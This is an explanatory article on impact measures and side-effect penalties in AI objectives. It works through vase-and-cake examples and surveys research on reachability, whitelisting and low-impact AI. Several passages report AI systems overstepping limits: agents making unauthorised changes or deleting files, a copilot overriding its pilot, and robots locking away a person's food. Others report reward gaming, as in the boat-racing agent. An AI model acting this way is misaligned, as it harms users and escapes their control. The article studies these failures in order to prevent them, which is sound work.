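# Telling an AI to preserve the present state or to preserve future options

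## What a protective clause is for and what reading it literally means

A protective clause is the part of an AI system's objective meant to protect whatever the task description does not mention. Designers need one because a system will trade away anything its objective leaves out. The clause usually takes one of two forms, "leave the world as it is" or "keep future options open". AI safety researchers have been trying to turn both into formulas since about 2016, starting with simulated robots on small grids. The problem now also arises with language-model agents, programs that carry out a user's request by sending emails, editing files and running commands.

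*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going around takes longer. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not require. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, similarly limits the term to disruptions the agent did not need to cause. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) also includes damage that the agent cannot avoid if it is to finish the task. This wider definition combines two decisions that the narrower one keeps separate, how to do a task and whether the task is worth its damage.

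### How the robot comes to break the vase

The robot can break the vase without malfunctioning. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score, describes the robot's situation with four terms. A *state* is a complete description of the room at one moment, including where the robot, the box and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as step to the left, that leads to a new state. The *reward* is the number the designer attaches to taking an action in a state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. Optimisation is the search for the policy whose rewards add up to the highest total.

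The reward does not depend on the vase, even though the vase is part of the state. A robot with a good model of the room can predict exactly how the vase will shatter and still have no reason to avoid breaking it, because a broken vase and an intact one score the same. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly indifferent to the rest of the environment, so that even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) describes the general problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want": when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values.

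*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small test environments that make this gap measurable. Each has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which represents what the designers want. In the side-effects environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. The performance function also subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. The researchers ran two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole suite. With some tuning, both learned to collect the reward quite well, but they did poorly on the performance function wherever the two functions differed.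 The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling what the reward leaves out.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the same outcome in coding agents that can run commands on a computer. The agent finishes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. Because the task looks done, the user may never check for the damage.

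### Why nobody can list everything that should stay unharmed

A penalty for breaking the vase would address only one of the many kinds of damage the robot could do. Amodei and colleagues note that their robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Leike and colleagues call writing out all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

Even a more careful designer would leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what follows from every action in every state of the world, and economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people routinely cannot write one. Drafters fail to think of some circumstances, skip others because thinking them through seems to take more effort than it is worth, and cannot describe others in terms that anyone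 could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for each reason in reward design. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, which would make a protective clause a normal part of reward design.

Logicians met a related difficulty decades earlier. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes posed the *frame problem*, which asks how a set of logical formulas can describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, we would expect it to still be blue. The two rules alone don't imply this, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The logician has to add a statement that it doesn't, and in general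 needs nearly one such statement for every pairing of an action with a property. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need close to a hundred thousand statements. The solution was to assume that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the "common sense law of inertia". Making that default precise took years, but researchers have now more or less solved the technical problem.

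Amodei and colleagues mention in a footnote that the side-effects problem is related to the frame problem, but the similarity is limited. The frame problem concerns what *will* stay the same, whereas the side-effects problem concerns what *should*, so a robot that solved the frame problem perfectly could still break the vase. The remedies are similar in form, since each is a single default that covers everything nobody listed.

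The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that "most things stay the same" holds only for a suitable choice of properties. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody cares about this property, but a designer who writes "change as little as possible" faces the same difficulty, because the formula has to specify which properties matter when measuring change.

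### Two defaults for a designer who does not know what people value

A *state-preserving objective* penalises differences between the world and a reference state. It is appealing because people arrange the places where they live and work. A vase, for example, is on the table because someone wanted it there. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects will be bad on average because they push the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. The designer does not need to know these preferences, since the arrangement of the room already reflects some of them. The argument concerns averages and places that people have put in order, so it has little force in a house that is on fire.

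An *option-preserving objective* penalises the loss of things that someone could still have reached or achieved. The argument for it starts from ignorance about the future. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same environment later. Someone may want to put flowers in the vase for a dinner party. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, the broken vase would not matter. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares the problem to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. An agent overfits the world to an incomplete objective when it turns all its resources to that objective. If it keeps many other goals attainable, it has probably kept the right one attainable as well. This argument assumes that actions with large effects on many stand-in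 goals are likely to have large effects on the true one, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) states explicitly.

Even a simple action can satisfy one clause and violate the other. If a robot moves the vase to a nearby shelf, the room has changed, but everyone can still do whatever they could do before. If it locks a cupboard and drops the only key down a drain, the room looks almost the same, but nobody can reach what is in the cupboard.

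Under either default, the designer still has to make some judgments about what people value. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure (a formula for how much an agent has affected its environment) probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people want. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The physical event is much the same whether the water is ordinary or special in some way, but people mind only if it is special. She hopes for a more modest "minimalistic value alignment", in which the agent may not do exactly what people want but at least avoids catastrophe.

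### Literal reading

An agent reads its objective literally when it does whatever scores best by the stated words or formula, whether or not the author meant it. An optimiser's search works this way. It ranks every available plan by the formula, and some may score higher than the few the author pictured while writing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as its reward. The designers intended the boat to finish the race, but it circled among the targets that gave points and never finished.

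An assistant that carries the box to the wrong window has a false belief about what the speaker meant, which a better grasp of language would correct. The box robot has a different fault, because its score doesn't depend on what it believes about its designer, even if it has an accurate belief. Better comprehension therefore doesn't help by itself, and a stronger search can make matters worse by finding more of the plans the designer overlooked.

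People rarely treat each other's instructions this way. If a farmer promises a hundred pounds of peas for next Tuesday and a hurricane destroys the crop, both sides understand that the promise did not cover hurricanes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that culture and law fill the gaps in contracts with such "implied terms", and they want researchers to build AI systems that can draw on the same sources. A protective clause is a cruder substitute, in which the designer writes down one very general implied term in advance.

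The two faults can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, through 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models changed something the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. In many of these cases, the model had failed to establish what the user meant. For example, when a user asked for Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to go to a colleague and the thread held two such emails, a model would often forward one without asking. On the 156 tasks without that kind of ambiguity, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of the runs that met the user's goal. In some of these, a model answered a customer's email, as the user asked, and then also commented on a linked internal ticket. That is more like the vase example,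 though the models had no explicit reward formula to maximise during the tasks. The figures are good evidence that capable systems still cause side effects, but they are only weak evidence of why.

A protective clause is part of the objective, so the agent reads it as literally as the rest. Amodei and colleagues warn that a robot penalized for any distance from the initial state would resist all changes, including those caused by nature or other people. In Krakovna's example, a robot rewarded for keeping options available gains by taking a person's sandwich away, because eating the sandwich would end all its other possible uses.

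### A price on change, or a ban

Most proposals write the clause as a subtraction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each time step $t$:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The designer compares $s_{t+1}$ with a *baseline* state $s'_{t+1}$, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns this comparison into a number. In a state-preserving objective, $d$ grows with the differences between the two states. In an option-preserving objective, it grows with what the agent could have reached or achieved from the baseline but no longer can. The *penalty weight* $\beta$, which some papers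 write as $\lambda$, sets how many points of task reward are subtracted for each unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) groups the method's difficulties by the same three choices of baseline, deviation measure and weight.

The formula has no separate term for changes the task required. Under a state-preserving $d$, the moved box is a deviation just as the broken vase is, and only the task reward can offset the penalty for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivery earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The straight route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 6. A moved box and a broken vase each count as one unit of deviation, and for simplicity the robot receives the penalty once, at the end.

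| Plan | Task reward | Deviation | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 3 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot goes through the vase. With a penalty weight between 2 and 4, it goes around the vase, as the designer wanted. At a weight of 5, it never sets out.

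Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette to argue for penalizing irreversible changes rather than forbidding them outright. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. A cooking robot forbidden from ever making the starting state unreachable could not make the omelette, however large the reward. With a penalty, it could. If an omelette earns 20 points and each broken egg loses 3, a three-egg omelette still nets 11, while dropping a fourth egg on the floor loses 3 more and earns nothing. A penalty can also reflect the size of the stakes. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes, it is acceptable to knock over a vase on the way to saving someone's life, but not an inhabited building.

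A protective clause can discourage useful work as well as damage. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that could grant one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. An explicit penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed as traps. It also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by the same amount.

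A finite penalty has another weakness, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well where the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. A designer can, for example, explicitly ban destroying the inhabited building. The penalty is meant for damage nobody thought to rule out, such as a broken vase.

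## Both objectives worked through in one small example

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box. The direct route breaks a vase, and the robot loses 1 point if it takes a detour around it. A person in the house will eat a cake on the table this afternoon unless the robot locks it in a cupboard. The robot also loses 1 point for locking the cake away, which it can undo later by opening the cupboard. Nobody can mend a broken vase or bring back an eaten cake.

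The designer wants the robot to take the detour and leave the cake alone. Either kind of protective clause can produce this behaviour, but either can also make the robot save the vase and keep the person from the cake.

### Four plans, scored four ways

The vase is intact or broken and the cake is present or eaten, which gives four states. A locked-up cake counts as present. These states omit the box for now because every plan below delivers it. The example also omits plans that deliver nothing, since they never total more than 0 here.

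The state-preserving score is the number of features (vase, cake) that end up different from a reference state. The option-preserving score is the share of the four states that are reachable from the reference state but not from the final state. The reference state is either the start (vase intact, cake present) or the do-nothing outcome (vase intact, cake eaten).

All four states are reachable from the start, because the vase can still break and the person can still eat the cake. (A state counts as reachable from itself.) Once the person has eaten the cake, only the two states with an eaten cake are reachable, and if the vase is also broken, only one is. The direct route therefore loses three of the four states compared with the start, for a reachability score of 0.75. Compared with the do-nothing outcome, from which only two states are reachable, it loses one and scores 0.25. A plan gets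 no credit for keeping states reachable if they were already unreachable from the reference state.

| Plan | Vase, cake at the end | Task reward | Features changed from start | Features different from do-nothing | States lost from start | States lost from do-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | broken, eaten | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Detour (wanted) | intact, eaten | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
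| Direct with lock | broken, present | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Detour with lock | intact, present | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty subtracted once, at the end, the plans total:

| Plan | Features, start | Features, do-nothing | States, start | States, do-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 − 2β | 10 − β | 10 − 0.75β | 10 − 0.25β |
| Detour (wanted) | 9 − β | 9 | 9 − 0.5β | 9 |
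| Direct with lock | 9 − β | 9 − 2β | 9 − 0.5β | 9 − 0.25β |
| Detour with lock | 8 | 8 − β | 8 | 8 |

### Comparing with the start

In the first column, the robot drives through the vase when β is below 1, and takes the detour and locks up the cake when β is above 1. At exactly 1, all four plans tie at 8. No weight makes the wanted plan strictly best, because it always ties with the plan that drives through the vase and locks up the cake. Each of these two plans gives up 1 point to prevent one change, and the formula treats protecting the vase from the robot the same as protecting the cake from its owner.

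Counting reachable states doesn't help. In the third column, the direct route scores highest when β is below 8/3 (about 2.7), and the detour with the lock scores highest when β is above that. At 8/3 those two tie at 8, and the wanted plan scores only about 7.7. If a designer saw the vase break during testing and raised the penalty far enough, the robot would switch to the detour with the lock and guard the cake.

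This is *interference*, where the agent prevents changes that people or nature would have made, in order to lower its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations in 2018. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for it that a designer can apply before building anything. The designer removes the task reward, so that the agent has only the protective clause to optimise, and checks whether doing nothing is still an optimal plan. If it isn't, the clause gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Both start-based clauses fail this test. With no box to deliver and no deduction for using the lock, the robot incurs a penalty if it does nothing and the person eats, but none if it locks the cupboard.

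The example's 1-point deduction for locking may be too small, so suppose locking subtracts *c* points instead. Under the first clause, the wanted plan still totals 9 − β, while the direct route with the lock totals 10 − *c* − β and the detour with the lock totals 9 − *c*. The wanted plan beats the direct route without the lock when β is above 1, and it beats the detour with the lock when β is below *c*. The clause therefore works only for β between 1 and *c*, or between 1 and 3 if locking subtracts 3 points. Under the start-based reachability clause, the same algebra gives a range from 4 to 2*c*, which is empty unless locking subtracts more than 2 points.

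So a start-based clause can work, provided that the robot loses more points by interfering than by avoiding its own damage. That is a lot to rely on, because the designer has to set β above the points lost by avoiding every side effect that matters and below the points lost by every interference available to the robot, including those nobody has thought of. If someone later fits the robot with a faster arm that can lock the cupboard with a loss of only half a point, no value of β will meet both conditions.

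The result for the first clause also depends on leaving the lock out of the feature count. If "cupboard locked" were a third feature, locking would add one change while preventing another, and the wanted plan would win for any β above 1. But the designer would then have to think of the lock in advance, which a protective clause was supposed to make unnecessary. Adding the feature also doesn't fix the reachability count, because the robot can undo the locking.

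### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

If the robot does nothing, the person eats the cake. Once the designer compares outcomes with that course of events, the eaten cake no longer counts as a loss. The wanted plan then has a penalty of zero under both measures, so its total stays at 9 however large β is.

With the feature count, the direct route totals 10 − β, so the wanted plan scores higher for any β above 1. With the reachability count, the direct route totals 10 − 0.25β, so β has to exceed 4. The thresholds differ only because the broken vase counts as one feature in the first measure and as a quarter of the states in the second. A weight of 4 on the reachability count is therefore as strict as a weight of 1 on the feature count, and a designer can't reuse a value of β from one measure in the other.

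At β = 5, for instance, both start-based clauses select the detour with the lock, with 8 points, while both do-nothing clauses select the wanted plan, with 9.

With either do-nothing clause, the robot leaves the cake alone, but for different reasons. The feature count penalises the robot for locking up the cake, since the person would otherwise have eaten it. The reachability count doesn't penalise locking, because the cake can still be eaten later. That robot leaves the cake alone only because it would lose a point for using the lock.

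Now suppose the cake is in the robot's way, so that shutting it in the cupboard *saves* half a point. Under the reachability count, the detour with the lock totals 9.5 and beats the wanted plan at every weight. Under the feature count, it totals 9.5 − β and loses to the wanted plan when β is above 0.5. Someone who comes looking for cake and finds the cupboard locked can fairly complain, even though every state they might have wanted is still technically reachable.

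### A chair that has to move

The reachability count looks better when the task itself requires a change. Suppose the robot must push a chair aside on either route, and anyone can push it back. The number of states doubles to eight, since the chair can be in place or moved in each of the original four.

The reachability scores don't change. Wherever the chair is, someone can move it back, so pushing it aside makes nothing unreachable. The direct route, for example, now loses two of eight states compared with doing nothing, so its score is still 0.25.

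Every plan that delivers the box raises the feature count by 1, and the count stays up until the chair is back in its place. With the do-nothing comparison, the wanted plan's score drops from 9 to 9 − β. If the robot loses 1 point for pushing the chair back, it will do so when β is above 1, which the household would probably like. But if the box stands where the chair was, the robot can't restore the chair without undoing the delivery. The wanted plan then beats the direct route for β above 1, as before, but once β exceeds 9, the robot scores higher by never setting out. With the reachability clause, β has no such upper limit in this example.

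The same holds for the box. If the feature count had included the box, every delivery would have added a further penalty of β. Under the reachability count, moving the box would have added no penalty as long as someone could carry it back.

### Using an option ends it

A designer might hope to avoid the question of comparison by telling the robot to keep as many states reachable as it can. The direct route leaves one state reachable, the wanted plan two, the direct route with the lock two, and the detour with the lock four. If each reachable state earns the robot *w* points, the totals are 10 + *w*, 9 + 2*w*, 9 + 2*w* and 8 + 4*w*. The direct route scores highest until *w* reaches 2/3, and after that the robot takes the detour and locks up the cake.

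All four states were reachable at the start, so rewarding each state that is still reachable ranks the plans in the same order as the start-based penalty for each state lost.

The robot locks up the cake because eating it would use up an option, which is also why the robot in Krakovna's example takes the sandwich. A robot that counts possibilities treats eating the cake as a loss, even though being able to eat it was the main reason for having it. After locking the cupboard, the robot still counts "eaten" as a reachable state because it *could* open the door. But it never will while it follows this rule, because opening the door would allow the number of reachable states to fall.

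Krakovna and colleagues work through a smaller version with just two states, which we can read as a whole cake and an eaten one. The agent can hold the first state or let it turn into the second for good. It earns a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task, which will require one state or the other. Write $F(0)$ for the probability that the task requires the whole cake and $F(1)$ for the probability that it requires the eaten one. Let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The agent does better by holding on to the cake whenever

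$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

The agent loses very little by keeping the cake whole, because the cake can always be eaten in one step. Once it is eaten, the agent can no longer do any task that needs a whole cake. With γ at 0.99, the agent gains by keeping the cake whole unless it considers the eaten-cake task at least a hundred times as likely as the whole-cake task. Better information about what people want would therefore rarely change its behaviour, unless that information were close to certain.

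Economists have long treated the loss of an option as a real cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) says that a firm making an irreversible investment "exercises, or 'kills,' its option to invest." In one example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. Building today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait.

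But the firm waits so that it can make a better decision about *using* the option. If the price rises, it builds. If the factory cost less than $642, it should build at once, because the income it would lose by waiting would exceed the value of staying flexible. The robot's total counts only reachable states and includes nothing for the pleasure of eating the cake, so the robot never has a reason to stop waiting.

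A similar problem arose in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a study in which a software copilot helped people steer a simulated lunar lander. Part of the copilot's reward was a rough stand-in for *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how much an actor's choices determine what happens next. The researchers simulated ten random continuations from each moment and rewarded the copilot for how widely the lander's final positions varied. With a small weight on this bonus, the 20 participants landed successfully 33% of the time, against 17% with a copilot trained without it. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing, though the purpose of the flight, would leave the lander unable to go anywhere else.

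One possible repair, proposed by Heitzig and Potham (2026) in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is to count a goal only to the extent that the person is likely to achieve it, given how the robot will behave. If the robot will never open a cupboard, the goal of eating the cake inside counts for nothing. Their robot still has a reason to stall when someone gives it an irreversible order, since the person can still choose while it waits. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal.

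In Heitzig and Potham's worked case, the person errs one time in ten and future success is discounted by 1% per step. By their formula, the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted is about 0.89 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the robot does best to ask for confirmation once. Asking once is a much more sensible amount of hesitation than locking the cupboard, though they have derived this result only for toy models and leave experiments to later work.

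A designer who writes either clause is therefore choosing both what to preserve and what to compare it with. In the example, the choice of what to preserve determined whether the robot was penalized for moving the chair and for using the lock. The choice of comparison determined whether a heavy penalty made the robot interfere with the person's meal. Replacing "leave the world as it is" with "keep future options open" changes only what is preserved, so a robot that still compares everything with the starting state will still lock up the cake.

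## How to specify preservation of the present state

A designer can specify "leave things as they are" in several ways. The simplest counts features, as in the vase-and-cake example, and the most elaborate compares forecasts of the whole world with and without the AI.

### Counting changed features

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested a feature count with the starting state as its baseline, as a point of comparison for a method of their own. With the penalty written as a subtraction, the robot's reward is

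$$R_{\text{final}}(s) = \theta_{\text{spec}}^{T} f(s) - \lambda\,\lVert f(s) - f(s_0)\rVert$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ lists the weights that the task gives to those features. The robot's starting state is $s_0$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

In a room with a vase on the shortest path, the robot went around the vase. The researchers then added a toy train running on a track, with a feature for each place the train could be and one for whether it was broken. The robot immediately stepped on the train and broke it. A running train keeps leaving its starting place, so the robot would have kept losing points for the train's location. Breaking the train changed the feature for whether it was broken but stopped the location features from changing.

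The count also depends on how finely the designer divides things into features. If the vase has one feature and each of five books has its own, disturbing all the books incurs five times the penalty of breaking the vase. Because the formula measures only the size of a difference, mending a vase that was broken at the start incurs the same penalty as breaking an intact one.

### Listing permitted changes

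The designer can list the changes the robot may cause and penalise all others, instead of listing what must stay the same. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this in 2018 called "whitelisting". The robot divides the scene into objects and keeps a probability for what kind of thing each one is. When an action shifts probability from one kind to another, the robot loses points in proportion to the shift, unless that change is on the list. Suppose the robot was 90% sure that an object was a vase, and after a collision it is 5% sure, with the rest now on "shards". If the list doesn't include vases becoming shards, the penalty is 0.85 units.

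Each entry has a direction, so the designer can permit "shards to vase" without permitting "vase to shards". Omissions are also less dangerous than in a list of bans, because a forgotten permission stops the robot from doing something harmless, while a forgotten ban lets it do damage. The online article *low impact* adds that a list of dangerous changes becomes less reliable as an AI gains the ability to affect new things.

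Such a list still misses changes that don't turn an object into a different kind of object. For example, a computer with all its files erased is still a computer. If the penalty also covers changes that people make, the robot has a reason to interfere with them.

It is also unclear how far a permission extends. In an example from *low impact*, someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink. A sensible designer would also permit the consequence that people notice their cars are pink. But a designer who permits every further consequence also permits pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, reports that Turner found some of the requirements for his later work only after whitelisting proved difficult.

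### Requiring that the start can be restored

A designer can avoid listing changes altogether by asking whether the robot could still put things back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the robot needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the robot is already there and 0 if it can never get there. *Unreachability* is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline:

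$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a robot two steps away from restoring the baseline has a reachability of 0.81 and a deviation of 0.19. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, the deviation is 0 for anything the robot can certainly undo, however long that takes.

If the robot breaks a vase that nobody can mend, it can never return to the baseline, so reachability drops to 0 and the deviation is 1. If it breaks a hundred vases, reachability is still 0 and the deviation is still 1, because the formula measures only the reachability of the state in which everything is whole, and one broken vase already makes that state unreachable. The clause therefore protects only the first vase. If a cooking robot has to break an egg, the clause no longer protects against any further irreversible damage once the egg is broken.

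Barnett points out that in a complex environment every action is irreversible in some sense, so the penalty would always be at its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues' own remedy was to average over many states instead of one, which makes the clause preserve future options.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, turned the same idea into a training method. A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. Their simulated robots learned two policies together, a forward policy rewarded for doing the ordinary task and a reset policy rewarded for returning to something like the starting state. For a running robot, that meant standing upright near where it began.

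Before the robot takes an action $a$ that the forward policy proposes in state $s$, the program checks $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates the reward the reset policy could still collect afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it estimates the probability that the reset will succeed. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the robot calls for a manual reset.

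In a small grid, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the robot needed to solve the task. In a harder simulation, where an arm could knock a puck out of the workspace, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the manual resets. Another grid had two equally good goals, one in a square the robot could never leave. The forward policy did not favor either goal, but the threshold kept the robot out of that square.

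The method was meant to save labour during training, and it has limits as a protective clause. Because the threshold works as a ban, Eysenbach and colleagues have to assume that the robot can undo at least one of the best outcomes of its task, which excludes tasks such as making an omelette. The robot also can't learn to avoid an irreversible state until it has been in that state or a similar one. And the method treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest weighting each type of reset separately, but the designer would then have to write a list again. The designer would also want to keep only the threshold once training ends, since a robot that ran its reset policy after every delivery would carry the box back.

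### Comparing with a world where the AI stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a much more powerful system in mind, one that could affect far more than a room. They give it the objective

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that no success at the task could be large enough to pay for unlimited impact.

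Their baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI forecasts the world if the signal arrives ($X$) and if it doesn't ($\neg X$), and its impact is the difference between the two forecasts. An earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, started from the same comparison.

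The two worlds can't match exactly, because the AI's existence alone puts some particles in different places. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of coarse variables and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a superintelligent AI would call for millions or billions of such variables, so that it couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. One penalty they suggest is

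$$R = \max_{w}\ \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|$$

which is the largest difference in probability for any one combination of values.

Because the formula compares forecasts, the AI isn't penalised for effects it couldn't predict. Suppose it makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The breakfast decided the election, but no forecast would have linked serving apricots to a win for Alice, so the impact counts as low. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is right, since many minor events could have swung an election that close.

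However, taking the maximum over combinations works badly with many variables. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low if the AI stays off. Every combination then has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If the AI forces ten of the variables to be high, each remaining combination has a probability of $2^{-90}$, so $R$ is only about $10^{-27}$. The penalty becomes noticeable only when the AI controls nearly everything, which is too late because the penalty is meant to catch it early. Half the *sum* of the differences would already be 0.999 when the AI controls ten variables. $R$ also can't exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty with no upper limit. They offer the formula only as one possibility and mention that softer versions could also work.

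The clause also blocks useful large-scale work. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a single low-impact AI won't aim the laser that would deflect it, because a saved Earth is very different from a destroyed one. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, one to compute the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only worlds in which the other stayed off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway because the second coordinate is missing, so each AI can do its part and still count as low-impact. This method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

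### What people's arrangements reveal about their preferences

The best argument for preserving the present state is still that people arranged it. A robot can also infer particular preferences from that arrangement. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet. People must have avoided walking on it, so a robot that has just arrived can reasonably infer that it should avoid walking there too.

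Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, which works out what a resident, Alice, probably wants from a single look at her home:

1. The designer describes states by features $f(s)$ and assumes that Alice's reward is $\theta^T f(s)$. The robot doesn't know the weights $\theta$.
2. The designer also assumes that Alice acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived. She almost always took the best action when it was much better than the others, and chose nearly at random when it made little difference.
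3. For a given guess at $\theta$, the robot considers every history that could have ended in the state it sees, $s_0$, and adds up the probabilities of those histories to get $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$.
4. It adjusts $\theta$ step by step towards the weights that make $s_0$ most probable. The result is $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$.
5. It then acts on $\theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\theta_{\text{spec}}$, the inferred weights plus the task it was given. (Here $\lambda$ sets the importance of the task, not of a penalty.)

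Suppose Alice has walked past the vase five times. To use invented numbers, she had a 50% chance of breaking it on each walk if she didn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she did. The vase would then survive all five walks with a probability of about 0.03 if she didn't care and 0.95 if she did, so finding it intact favours "she cares" by about 30 to 1. Walking on an ordinary carpet leaves no mark, so the carpet's condition is almost no evidence of whether she minds walking on it.

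In one experiment, a toy train stopped running if it went 10 steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started and one when the robot arrived. The robot's task reward was only for standing at a purple door. From the missing battery and the running train, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It picked up the last battery, went to the door and left the door only to deliver the battery to the train. Robots with a feature-count penalty or a relative-reachability penalty let the train run down, because both penalties treat using up a battery as a side effect. A penalty on change can't distinguish the changes people want from those they don't, but inferring Alice's preferences allowed the robot to do so in this case.

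The inference works only for things people had a chance to affect. In another room the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided that vase under both penalty methods, and also when the researchers changed the algorithm to allow for Alice having started somewhere else. Shah and colleagues mention the larger case of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but it is there in spite of what they do, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it.

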